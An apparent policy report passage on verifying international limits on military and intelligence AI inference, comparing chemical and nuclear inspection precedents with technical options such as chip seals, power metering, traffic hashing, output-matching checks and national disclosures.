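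The rules give governments reasons not to request an inspection. The accuser has to disclose some of its intelligence, the host gets days to clean up the site, and the Council may consider making the accuser pay for an abusive request. If inspectors found nothing, the result would also help the host, even if the accuser still suspected it. Members have preferred less confrontational methods, and the OPCW has sent ad hoc missions to countries including Syria, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

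In the latest case, the Washington Post reported that Sudan's authorities had secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons. In November 2026 the OPCW's director-general said that some members had asked for clarification under Article IX, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A government has ten days to answer such a request. *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (Matiashe, 2026) reports that the day after the director-general spoke, the members approved a list of African states for the next Council term that left Sudan out.

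An unused procedure is also hard to keep ready. The OPCW reported that 51 of its 193 members had not named a point of entry for inspectors, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use. Twelve hours' notice would leave little time to settle either.

Inspectors knew for about a decade that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was unreliable, but they needed a change of government to find the undeclared munitions. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that it declared. Inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration and never accepted it as complete. After the government of Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new authorities gave the inspectors access and documents. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations may have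 been involved in addition to the 26 that Syria had declared. In May 2026, inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the findings "a momentous discovery", according to UN Geneva (2026).

Most of this procedure would work for counting chips at a classified data centre. Inspectors can count servers with the screens dark and the labels covered. Inspectors who choose rooms at random would catch a large violation more often than a small one. If a site has 20 locked rooms and undeclared chips fill five of them, inspectors who choose five rooms at random have an 81 per cent chance of finding some, compared with 25 per cent if the chips are all in one room.

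The timetable would also work better at large sites than at small ones. Ten thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 160 tonnes and would be difficult to truck away unnoticed in the 24 hours before anyone starts recording departures. Sixteen H100s fill only two servers, which would fit in a van. Even after monitoring starts, inspectors are not allowed to search departing staff or their private cars, and some versions of the H100 fit in a backpack.

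The same rules would be almost useless for checking what the chips compute. The host can log off a chemical plant's computers without hiding any chemicals, but in a data centre the computers are the evidence. Chemicals also persist. Samples that the OPCW took in August 2025 from decayed barrels buried in Syrian soil still contained a chemical warfare agent and a breakdown product. An operator could stop a forbidden AI workload and delete its files soon after the notice arrived, and five days later the inspectors would find the same machines doing permitted work, such as translating radio traffic.

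### Paragraph 14: nuclear material that leaves inspection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection, to check that countries without nuclear weapons do not turn civilian nuclear material into bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars those countries from making nuclear weapons but not from powering warships with reactors. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement covers this case. IAEA (2023) explains that Australia's version, Article 14, lets the country use safeguarded material for submarine propulsion if it first makes an arrangement with the agency.

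The state first tells the IAEA about the activity and promises that the material will not go into a nuclear explosive. The two then agree when safeguards will stop, and safeguards must resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use. The state can keep the submarine's design and movements secret during this period, and the text rules out any "approval or classified knowledge of the military activity" by the agency. The IAEA still learns the total quantity and composition of the material outside safeguards, as well as any exports of it.

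No country has yet completed such an arrangement. Canada considered nuclear submarines in the 1980s but dropped the plan. Australia may be the first, since it intends to acquire eight nuclear submarines under AUKUS, its partnership with Britain and the United States. Its talks with the IAEA were continuing in June 2026, according to the Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, in *Agenda item 11* (2026). They covered how to treat new facilities and how to draw the "Material Balance Area", the zone where inspectors account for all material entering and leaving. The Mission has told the IAEA's Board of Governors that Britain and the United States may not transfer nuclear material to Australia until the arrangement is in place.

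Other governments object both to the submarines and to how Australia is negotiating. The Australian Permanent Mission defends the right to negotiate in confidence and warned in March 2026 against "attempted interference". China has insisted on a separate agenda item about AUKUS. The Board was still discussing the transfer of nuclear material in September, when Britain delivered the *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office, 2026). The IAEA's director general will send the finished arrangement to the Board for "appropriate action", which leaves open whether the Board has to approve it.

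Brazil is negotiating with the IAEA and ABACC, the inspectorate it shares with Argentina, over "special procedures" for its own nuclear submarine, according to the Australian Permanent Mission's 2025 statement *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*. Brazil's case may be harder because it makes its own fuel, while Australia's partners plan to supply sealed reactors with the fuel already inside. South Korea also has nuclear submarine plans, and the IAEA's chief, Rafael Grossi, has welcomed its commitment to non-proliferation, according to The Korea Herald's *IAEA chief welcomes S. Korea's nonproliferation commitment amid nuclear submarine plans* (2026). InDepthNews argues that the Australian and Brazilian terms will set precedents for later applicants such as South Korea and Japan. The first government to negotiate similar terms for classified AI inference could also set precedents for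 others.

Paragraph 14's best idea for AI is that a state reports a quantity without describing its use. Suppose a government moves 30,000 H100-equivalents from an inspected commercial data centre to a classified network. Inspectors could count the chips when they left and again when they came back. This would be simpler than accounting for submarine fuel, because a reactor burns some of its uranium and inspectors have to calculate how much should return. Chips do not get used up this way, and the host could hand over any that broke.

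The comparison fails if the limit concerns how chips are used. To make a bomb from submarine fuel, a state has to remove the fuel, and the shortfall should show up when inspectors account for the material again. But a state can misuse chips without moving them and later return every one. Nuclear inspectors also have a rough minimum to look for, because they treat 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as about enough for a first bomb. Inference has no such minimum, because a single server can do a small amount of forbidden AI research. Paragraph 14 would leave the count intact under a cap on chips, but it would stop inspection where a ban on uses was hardest to check.

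### The American right to refuse

After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret nuclear programme, the IAEA developed the Additional Protocol, a supplement to safeguards agreements that gives inspectors more information and wider access. Under the standard text, the agency can usually ask to visit a location on 24 hours' notice.

The United States accepted safeguards voluntarily, since the NPT recognises it as a nuclear-weapon state and does not require it to accept them on its own programmes. The IAEA describes both the American and the British safeguards agreements as "voluntary offer" agreements. The US Additional Protocol, in force since 2009, follows the standard text closely, but Article 1.b adds a national security exclusion. It allows the United States to refuse any access that would expose "activities with direct national security significance", or locations and information associated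 with them.

The United States decides for itself what falls under the exclusion. It may offer managed access to a sensitive site instead, but it does not have to. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a host that covers a machine to try to show by other means that the machine isn't being used for a banned purpose. The American exclusion has no such requirement, so inspectors may learn nothing about an excluded site. Unlike Paragraph 14, it also doesn't require a report of how much material the site holds.

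Excluding US security programmes from inspection does little damage to nuclear safeguards, because the IAEA is not trying to show that the United States has no weapons programme. The United States first offered to accept inspections in the 1960s, largely to reassure countries that feared safeguards would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage. An inference limit, by contrast, would have to restrain the United States and China above all, and excluding their security programmes would leave out much of what each wanted to check about the other.

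An exclusion for "locations" could do as much harm as one for "activities". At a shared site such as Fort Bliss, the United States could argue that the whole building was associated with national security and keep inspectors from the commercial chips too. China would presumably insist on the same right. If negotiators could not avoid such an exclusion, they could at least add the reporting rule from Paragraph 14, so that a state refusing entry still had to declare the number and type of chips inside.

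### Information barriers

A government may be willing to prove something about a secret object without letting anyone see it. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to find a way to put plutonium from dismantled weapons under inspection. The two countries would submit the plutonium voluntarily and promise never to use it in weapons again. Both kept the mass and shape of weapon parts secret, and Russia also classified the proportions of different isotopes in its plutonium.

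The solution was an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed result. It works as follows:

1. The owner places a closed container in a shielded chamber.
2. A detector measures the energies of the gamma rays coming from the container. Plutonium-239 and plutonium-240 emit different energies, so a computer inside the barrier can calculate *R*, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239.
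3. A second detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 emits them at a known rate, which gives its mass, *m*.
4. The computer estimates the total mass of plutonium, *M*, ignoring small amounts of other forms.
5. It checks that plutonium is present, that *R* is below 0.1 (a sign of weapons-grade material) and that *M* is above an agreed minimum. It then turns on a green or red light for each result and shows nothing else.

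The fourth step uses the formula

*M ≈ m × (1 + 1/R)*

For example, if the container holds 120 grams of plutonium-240 and *R* is 0.06, the total is about 2.1 kilograms. If the minimum is 2 kilograms, the light turns green, and the inspector never sees the numbers.

The host and the inspectors both have to trust the inspection device. The host worries that it could store or transmit secrets, and the inspectors worry that a hidden switch could make it always show a passing result. Each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment. To address this, they can build several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. They can also test the device on unclassified plutonium with all the data visible.

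A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory at Sarov built a device that could switch between an open mode for such tests and a secure mode for secret objects. In June 2009, the laboratory demonstrated both modes to Russian and American specialists using several kilograms of plutonium. The demonstration is good evidence that the device can work. But the Trilateral Initiative had ended in 2002. Its participants had drafted a model legal agreement, but neither Russia nor the United States submitted weapons material under it, so nobody knows whether they would have accepted the device for routine inspections.

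In 2007, Britain and Norway began studying whether inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could help check that another country had dismantled a warhead, without learning how to build one. In an exercise in Norway in June 2009, the two countries swapped their real roles, with Norwegians playing a nuclear-armed host and Britons playing the inspectors. The inspectors used seals, tags and a jointly designed information barrier to follow a mock bomb through dismantlement. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on managed access to sensitive facilities.

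The exercises showed that a host could let such inspectors follow an object through sensitive buildings while protecting its design. They could not establish whether the object was a real warhead to begin with, which specialists call the initialisation problem. If a host presents a convincing fake, inspectors can track it perfectly and verify its destruction without any real warhead being destroyed. The exercises also used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, so they tested the procedures more thoroughly than the physics of the measurements.

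The initialisation problem would also arise with a state's first declaration of its chips. A device that gives only yes-or-no answers could work for chips too, perhaps by confirming that a site held fewer than 10,000 without revealing the actual number.

A barrier that checks the workload is much harder to build. Plutonium emits the same radiation whether or not its owner wants it to, but a chip has no equivalent signature of its workload. The barrier would probably have to rely on records from the host's own machines, which the host could falsify. An information barrier for warheads can also use simple electronics that both sides understand, while an AI server contains hundreds of billions of transistors and runs constantly changing software.

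A warhead that inspectors have measured and sealed will still be the same warhead days later. A seal on a server shows only that nobody has opened or moved it, and the operator can still load a different model within minutes or give a new task to one already in memory within seconds. Passing one check would therefore provide very little assurance about the next hour, so the checks would have to be almost continuous.

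More frequent checks bring back the risk of leaks. If inspectors could choose a new threshold each time, ten yes-or-no answers could narrow the range of possible chip counts by a factor of about 1,000 (2¹⁰ = 1,024). Even with a fixed threshold, a daily answer about the level of use could reveal the tempo of operations. Inspecting a warhead takes only a few measurements, so its owner can judge in advance how much information they could leak in total.

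### How far the precedents reach

Governments have opened very secret sites to inspectors when they wanted an agreement. By August 2025, states had destroyed all 72,304 tons of chemical weapons they had declared to the OPCW, and the United States had finished its share in July 2023, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. Much of that work took place at military depots. Washington and Moscow went further in the START treaties, which combined data exchanges with inspections of missile bases. Harack and colleagues point out that new ways of verifying missiles made more agreements possible near the end of the Cold War, including the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

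Host states did not have to trust the inspectors, because they could escort them, cover sensitive items and restrict their instruments. Chips, like missiles, are made in factories and have serial numbers, and inspectors can count them without switching them on. The record of these inspections is a good reason to think that inspectors could check a cap on chips at classified sites.

Inspectors at military nuclear and chemical sites mostly checked objects that they could count, weigh or sample. The most intrusive checks often concerned weapons that the host had agreed to give up, such as the nerve gas awaiting destruction at an American depot. A classified AI system may be supporting operations during an inspection, so its owner has more to lose from the visit. Harack and colleagues regard rules about computation as a fundamentally new problem, because states have such difficulty making credible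 claims about what their computers are doing. The precedents therefore offer little support for a ban on certain uses of AI, and not much more for a cap on computation.

The great powers have also kept exemptions for themselves. The NPT lets five states have nuclear weapons, and safeguards in those states are mostly voluntary. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives every member the same duties and lets each keep up to one tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as protective research. But the 1998 American law that implements it allows the president to refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The treaty contains no such right. No member has requested a challenge inspection in the United States, so it is not known whether a president would refuse one.

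An exemption of this kind would be far more damaging in an inference limit. Five companies own most of the world's AI computing capacity, and all except Meta have agreements to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. If Washington could bar inspectors from any data centre associated with classified work, it could exempt a large part of the world's AI capacity from inspection by placing a few military servers in each building.

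## Checking inference on an isolated network without reading it

A government that admits inspectors to a classified data centre must still decide what to prove to them. Suppose a signals intelligence agency runs 1,000 H100s on an air-gapped network, which under the earlier assumptions can process about 86 billion tokens a day. The agency might claim that the site holds no more than 1,000 chips, that the chips performed no more than a stated amount of computation, that they did no training, or that nobody used them for a banned purpose. The claims get harder to verify in roughly that order, because each requires evidence from closer to the classified work.

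| Claim | Main measurement | What the host gives away | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No more than a set number of chips | Counts, seals and cameras | Capacity and chip maker | Chips in a hidden room or at another site |
| No more than a stated amount of use | Electricity meters on the servers | Total use, and tempo if inspectors read the meters often | An unmetered power source, or more work per hour than expected |
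| No training | Slow links between groups of chips | The layout of the network | Small training runs, or inference that supplies training elsewhere |
| No banned purpose | Reading or screening the requests and answers | Targets, questions and methods | Disguised requests, or too many false alarms |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. The verifier has to confirm that the declared work ran, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. A ban on certain uses requires all four, while a cap on chips requires only the search for hidden chips.

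Their methods are meant for thousands of chips running for several months. The agency's site is at or below the bottom of that range, and they warn that a small deployment could go undetected within the margin of error of external sensors.

### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors could check the number of chips with existing equipment, much as they would check a chip registry. They could count the servers, open a random sample and point cameras at the doors. They could also put a seal bearing a random, very hard-to-copy pattern on each server, photograph the seal, and compare it with the photograph on the next visit.

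A thousand chips fill only 125 servers, so counting them is a small job. Repairs are more trouble. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year, technicians would have to break a seal about once a week, and someone would have to confirm each time that one chip went in and one came out. The host could keep the broken chips for inspectors to examine.

The check fails if the host hides chips elsewhere in the building. Nuclear inspectors deal with a similar problem by checking a plant's design and visiting during construction to look for hidden rooms and piping. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. The host has to reveal the site's capacity, unless the parties use an information barrier that confirms only that the total is below the limit.

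### Measuring how much the chips ran

A limit on chip-hours is the easiest usage limit to check. A meter on the equipment that powers each server can record when the server is on. Chip-hours are a coarse measure, but cloud companies already bill by them and many instruments can track them.

An operator could try to make working chips look idle. In Kimpson and colleagues' threat model, the operator controls the chips' clocks, number formats and idle states, and the verifier sees only the power reading. An agreement could avoid this problem by counting every hour a server is powered on, whatever its chips are doing. An agency under a tight cap would then have to switch servers off instead of leaving them idle. If the meter displayed only a running total and inspectors read it once a year, they would learn the annual use but not which weeks were busy. They would still have to look for hidden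 power cables and unmetered generators.

A limit on operations is much harder to check, because the fraction of a chip's speed that software achieves ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. The verifier has to estimate how many chip-hours, *H*, the declared work should have taken:

*H = C ÷ (3,600 × r × u)*

Here *C* is the number of operations declared, and *r* and *u* are, as before, the chip's speed and the fraction of it achieved. In 30 days the agency's chips run for 720,000 chip-hours. Suppose it declares two trillion tokens, which take 4 × 10²³ operations with the 100-billion-weight model used earlier. If *u* is 20 per cent, that work took about 556,000 chip-hours, leaving 23 per cent of the machine time unexplained. If the agency's engineers secretly reached 40 per cent, the work took only 278,000 chip-hours, and 61 per cent of the time was free for other work.

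The host therefore has a reason to understate its software's efficiency. The verifier could assume that every operator reaches the best efficiency achievable in practice, but then an honest agency with inefficient software could not account for all its chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help such an operator improve, but few governments would want to help a rival's intelligence agency run its AI faster.

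### Ruling out training

Inspectors could rule out large training runs by using the slow links between groups of 128 chips described earlier. When groups train a model together, they must combine their calculations of how every weight should change. For a model with 100 billion weights at two bytes each, each full exchange of these calculations is 200 gigabytes. If 128 H100s each process 1,000 tokens a second during inference, the group handles about half a megabyte of text a second. If inspectors limited the group's outside link to one megabyte a second, inference could continue normally, but one 200-gigabyte exchange would take more than two days. A large training run needs thousands of exchanges, although compression can make each one smaller.

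Inspectors would trace the cables, fit the slow links and seal them. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably need only minor modifications to existing technology and no access to code, so the host would reveal the layout of its network but none of its work. The method is better suited to reading text than to analysing drone video, because video needs faster links that could also carry training data. Harack and colleagues add that fixed groups would hamper many permitted activities, and that the wiring may be hard to change if the parties later adjust the threshold.

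Slow links cannot stop a training run that fits inside one group. At full speed, 128 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, in about three months. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, needs far less computation. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once a model's weights have spread widely. An intelligence agency may also have an ordinary reason to fine-tune a model on its own intercepts, so a complete ban on training would prohibit some work that the exemption for existing models was supposed to protect.

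A site that runs only inference can also contribute to training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning on computers around the world. Machines that the developers did not trust ran inference to generate the responses used in training. An air-gapped site could do the same by sending out its responses on disks, and the host could truthfully claim that the site's chips did no training. To detect this, the verifier has to know which jobs ran.

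### Recording traffic and committing to logs

A network tap copies the data passing along a cable. Taps between individual chips would capture the most, but data there moves at around a terabyte a second, and installing them would mean modifying proprietary, leading-edge chip hardware. Between servers, the flow is nearer 100 gigabytes a second and the equipment is easier to modify, but taps there would miss whatever happens inside each server. In both places, a tap could store only a random sample of the data. Baker and colleagues describe using that sample to establish that the cluster ran only the declared program as an unsolved problem.

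*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* avoids much of the storage problem by watching only the traffic in and out of the data centre and keeping a fingerprint of it. The procedure would work roughly like this:

1. The tap computes a hash of each piece of traffic. A hash is a short string that changes completely if anyone alters the data, and it cannot practically be turned back into the data.
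2. The tap stores the hash with the time, while the host keeps the traffic itself.
3. The verifier later chooses some periods, and the host produces the traffic for them.
4. Equipment that the verifier trusts hashes the traffic again. If the hashes match, the host has not changed the record.
5. The host shows that its declared jobs account for the traffic.

The stored hashes commit the host to one version of events before it knows which parts the verifier will check. If the host adds random data to each record before hashing it, the hashes reveal nothing useful about the content, but their number and timing could still show when the agency was busy.

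Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the traffic adds around 0.01 per cent or less to the cost of the inference. The bigger problem is security, because the agency has to keep copies of secrets it might otherwise delete. They suggest keeping the data for only a few days, or letting the verifier pick from the hashes without seeing the content, so that the host stores only the chosen sample.

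A job that runs for weeks on data already inside the cluster and produces one page of results would send little traffic across the boundary. The verifier would have to compare the traffic with the chip-hours used, which reintroduces the uncertainty about efficiency.

Estimates of readiness differ. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused effort, though they see many unanswered questions about using them at scale. Scher and Thiergart expect that one type of secure processor, which would sit beside existing AI chips inside a tamper-proof enclosure, could take less than two years to design and test. Baker and colleagues believe operators could probably get around such devices until research makes substantial progress. Much of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different work, since building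 a recorder may be quick but working out what its records prove against a hostile state will take longer.

### Matching outputs to the declared model

Once the verifier has authentic traffic, it can test whether the declared model produced it. *DiFR* (2025) describes one such test. The operator first specifies the model's weights, its arithmetic precision, the settings for choosing words and the random seed (the number that fixes any random choices). The verifier then runs the recorded inputs and outputs through its own trusted copy of the model, scores each token against what the specified process should have produced, and flags the batch if the overall score passes a threshold found by experiment.

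The threshold is necessary because two honest runs can give different answers. Chips may add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently, and a tiny difference can change which word the model picks. Some models also send a request through different parts of the neural network depending on which other requests arrive at the same time. Baker and colleagues list six such sources of variation and think relatively straightforward methods can remove them all. One method is to rerun the whole batch, but on a classified system, checking one request this way would expose every request in the batch.

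*TOPLOC* (2025) has the operator save a compact record of the model's internal calculations as it generates text. The record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, less than a thousandth of the space needed to store the calculations directly. In experiments, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the precision, and raised no false alarms. An agency processing a billion tokens a day would produce about 8 gigabytes of these records, which would fit on a portable drive.

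*INTELLECT-2* describes using TOPLOC to check responses generated on untrusted machines. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating the responses, and checking only a random sample can save more time. The system rewarded contributors for valid work and penalized them for invalid work, and contributors could not tell which responses would be checked. If a classified site achieved that 100-fold speedup, about ten H100s could check everything that 1,000 produced.

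A verifier can score perfectly in an experiment and still have an error rate above zero. If it raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest samples, for example, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a site handling 86 million requests a day would face about 260,000 false alarms a day if the verifier checked every request.

The tests also address a commercial form of cheating, in which a provider charges for one model and runs a cheaper one. A state that wants to hide work does not need to swap models. It can run the declared jobs honestly alongside a secret one, and every declared output will pass. It can also inflate its declaration, for example by listing the same translation job several times to explain hours spent on something else. Checks for duplicates would catch the crudest version of this.

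The verifier also needs a copy of the model, which may be secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, could let the operator keep the weights secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) applies them to commercial AI services and lists what the proofs still reveal, including the request, the visible answer, the number of tokens and the timing. A paying customer already has this information, but a foreign inspector would learn the agency's questions and the pace of its work. The design also deliberately withholds the total number of requests. This protects a company's business, but inspectors would need the total to enforce a cap on computation.

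### Rerunning secret work in a data centre both sides trust

Most of these tests must run somewhere neither side can steal data or rig the result. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and secure together. Baker and colleagues outline a "trusted cluster", for which the verifier supplies and guards the computers while the host controls the space around them. The host blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and checks that they carry no data out. The computers compare the logs they receive with the earlier hashes, rerun a sample, and release only a short result such as "pass".

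The sample can be small. Rerunning 300 requests would probably expose a log in which 1 per cent of entries are false, by the same arithmetic as for chips on a register. If only 0.1 per cent are false, the verifier needs to rerun about 3,000.

Choosing the computers is harder. A rerun is most accurate on the type of chip the host used, but a Chinese verifier would then have to trust Nvidia's chips, and an American one Huawei's. Simulating a rival's chip on trusted hardware would take around 10,000 times as much computation, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed. The host could instead convert its software to run on the verifier's chips, and the two sides could look for discrepancies. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes combining network taps with a closed auditing environment and controlling how information moves between them, so that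 the two sides don't need chips that both trust.

Few intelligence agencies would send real intercepts, even encrypted, to a building that a rival helps to run. An agency would more readily accept a few trusted computers inside its own compound, and the sampling figures suggest that a few would be enough. But the host would then control the surroundings, so the verifier would worry more about tampering. Harack and colleagues list a roadmap to a realistic neutral data centre among the research still needed.

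### Security features on the chip

The AI chips could also produce records of their own work. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software can use a secret key inside the chip to sign a certificate showing which model produced which output from which input. With confidential computing, two parties can also supply encrypted data to a program they have both approved, without either seeing the other's data.

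Nvidia's H100 supports confidential computing on the AI chip itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers this the form of confidential computing currently most relevant to AI governance, but concludes that using such features to verify workloads still requires research and development. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of them to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy-technology non-profit, but none of the partners was trying to break into the chip.

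A state that owns the chips can take them apart in its own laboratories. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 across its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

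Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about existing confidential computing features, which they think could quickly help govern an important part of the world's AI chips. They expect new features to take several years to spread. For a classified site, the more pessimistic view of existing chips is safer, since the operator has physical custody of the chips and an intelligence service's budget.

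### What the air gap changes

An air gap makes a site's boundary easier to watch. A commercial data centre may have thousands of customers and many fast internet connections. At an isolated site, inspectors might have to watch only a few cables and a transfer desk where staff copy files onto disks. Isolation also helps control the model. Harack and colleagues suggest keeping copies of a model in a few locations behind strict physical controls and air gaps, so that a verifier could check whether anyone had modified the model.

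Many classified networks, however, connect several buildings, so the cluster's boundary includes encrypted lines to analysts elsewhere. A tap on those lines can help verify compliance with a treaty only if the host shares the decryption keys with equipment that both sides trust, which would weaken the host's encryption.

Remote attestation, in which a chip sends its signed certificate to a distant verifier, is unavailable on an isolated network. On a connected network, the verifier can send the chip a fresh random number, which the chip includes in its reply to show that the certificate is new. This exchange takes seconds. Across an air gap, a courier has to carry the number in and the certificate out, and the operator could change the workload several times before the reply arrives. Certificates can therefore support a monthly or yearly audit, but they can't show in real time what the chips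 are doing.

Very little evidence has to leave the building. Software can combine a month of hashes into a single 256-bit hash, which takes 64 characters to write down. A clerk could copy this hash onto paper, and it would commit the agency to the whole month's log.

A 256-bit hash is as long as a modern encryption key, so the host might fear that a rigged device would print a stolen key in place of the hash. The host can guard against this by calculating the hash on its own computer and releasing the printout only if the two match. The same precaution works for any result the host can predict, so it does not work if the verifier's test is secret.

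A foreign device inside the building could also contain a hidden transmitter or a means of sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest precautions like those for warhead detectors. The design would be simple and published, and the host would take apart a random sample of the devices. The devices would have no outside connection, and inspectors would read them on site under supervision, as nuclear inspectors do. Harack and colleagues note that manufacturers could make such devices in older chip factories, perhaps with both sides taking part. A leading AI chip is too complex to check this way, because techniques that might verify its whole structure would destroy it.

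The methods also differ in how many devices they need. Precise power measurements might need a sensor on each of the 1,000 chips, and even one per server would put 125 foreign devices inside the agency's computer room. A boundary tap might need only a handful. A host worried about spying would probably prefer the tap, even though it provides less information about the work inside.

Harack and colleagues also propose research into data centres built in shipping containers. Inspectors could examine a container and set up continuous monitoring before the armed forces moved it to an undisclosed location. The other side would know what was in the container but not where to aim a missile. If the container had no network connection, its monitors would have to store evidence until a courier collected it. The parties would also have to agree on how long a container could stay out of contact.

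### Why a ban on purposes reaches the content

A model may use the same weights, power and number of tokens whether it is summarising intercepted messages or papers on how to build better models. The two jobs differ in the text of the requests and answers, so a verifier cannot distinguish them without some way of examining that text.

Baker and colleagues consider three ways to check inference on an isolated network. Software with fixed rules is predictable, but its designers have to foresee every kind of violation. Human auditors can investigate anything odd, but they remember what they read. An AI auditor could examine the logs inside a trusted data centre and report only whether they comply, and the operators could then erase its memory. If it wrongly flagged one request in 10,000, it would raise 8,600 false alarms a day at a site that handles 86 million daily requests. Someone would have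 to read the flagged text to resolve these alarms, or the verifier would have to ignore most of them.

The test could also become a way of spying. A verifier wants to keep its questions secret so that the host cannot prepare for them. But it might secretly ask whether the logs mention a particular submarine, and even a one-word answer would be valuable intelligence. If the host reviews every question in advance, it can remove such a question, but it also learns which words to avoid. The six-task research on leakage that Daley cites is little help, because limiting how much information leaves the network does not protect a secret that a one-word answer can reveal.

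Cryptography cannot supply the judgement that some checks need. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that drafts an assessment of whether an employee is fit for work. Checking the draft requires a physician's opinion. The paper cites earlier results showing limits on how quickly anyone can verify computations that depend on an outside source such as the physician, even when nothing needs to be kept private. Deciding whether a piece of mathematics is for codebreaking or for designing a better AI model may similarly require an expert who knows how the agency plans to use it.

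An agency can more easily prove that it did a particular job than that it never did a banned one. It could open the logs of its least sensitive work, such as translating foreign newspapers, and let the verifier rerun a sample. If those logs covered 95 per cent of the site's chip-hours, the remaining 5 per cent would equal 50 chips running continuously. By the earlier estimate, those chips could run 1,000 AI agents at 50 tokens a second each, and the verifier would have to trust the agency's account of what the agents were doing.

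### Vehicles and weapons

AI inside vehicles and weapons is the hardest to check because the computers move and have no fixed boundary to watch. A drone may be hundreds of kilometres from the nearest inspector, its crew can load new software in the field, and the enemy may destroy the evidence along with the drone. A monitoring device that reported the drone's position would help the enemy find it.

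A cap on chips could still cover much of this hardware if inspectors counted the computing modules at the factory. Suppose an army has 100,000 drones, each with a module one-fiftieth as fast as an H100. Together the modules would match 2,000 H100s in raw speed, although scattered modules with little memory cannot do the work of a data centre. A rough count might therefore be enough for a limit on total inference.

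A ban on certain uses, such as choosing targets without human approval, would require inspectors to examine the software that recognises targets. An enemy who understood that software could learn to fool it. Harack and colleagues expect that detailed rules for weapons would still face political resistance, even with the most suitable verification methods.

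## What governments could disclose without admitting inspectors

Most governments would rather give a rival figures than let its inspectors into an intelligence agency. A government could announce how many AI chips its military runs, confidentially list its classified sites, or promise not to use AI for certain purposes, without opening its air-gapped networks to inspectors. The other parties would have to judge each statement against what they can learn from satellites, chip sales and informants, so a disclosure is most useful when that evidence would contradict a lie.

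| Disclosure | Who receives it | What could show that it is false | Form of limit it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total of military AI chips | The public or the other parties | Chip sales records, if the error is large | Cap on chips held |
| Confidential list of sites | The other parties | A site that satellites or a defector reveal | Cap on chips held |
| Notice of large expansions | The other parties | Construction or purchases without notice | Cap on chips held, alongside a total |
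| Sealed declaration | Everyone gets a code now, and the other parties get the contents in stages | An opened record that does not match the code, or a missing site | Cap on chips held |
| Spending report | The United Nations and the public | Published budgets and contracts | None directly |
| Statement on permitted uses | The public | A leak or a captured device | Ban on certain uses, as a promise only |
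| Incident report | The other government | The recipient's own evidence of the incident | None directly |
| Domestic review | A legislature, auditors or inspectors general | The reviewers' own access to records | Any, if foreigners believe the reviewers |

### A national total

The simplest disclosure is a single total for the H100-equivalents that a state uses for military, intelligence and other classified work. The United States set a nuclear precedent in May 2010, when it announced that its stockpile had held 5,113 warheads in September 2009, without revealing their locations or designs. Russia and China did not respond with their own figures. Later US updates depended on who was in office, as the first Trump administration stopped them in 2019 and the Biden administration resumed them in 2021.

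A state could declare its total number of AI chips to support a cap on chips held. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents for classified use and a state declares 60,000. Assuming the 100-billion-weight model used earlier, a rival could calculate that the state processes at most about 5 trillion tokens a day. The rival would not learn how the state divides the chips between air defence and codebreaking. A state that found this too revealing could declare only that it was below the cap.

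Outsiders would detect only a large lie. The 3 per cent error in the earlier accounting example would hide 30,000 chips, half as many as the state declares here for classified use. The state could also lower the total by defining narrowly what counts. If the count covered only government-owned machines, a ministry could reduce its figure by renting chips from a cloud company.

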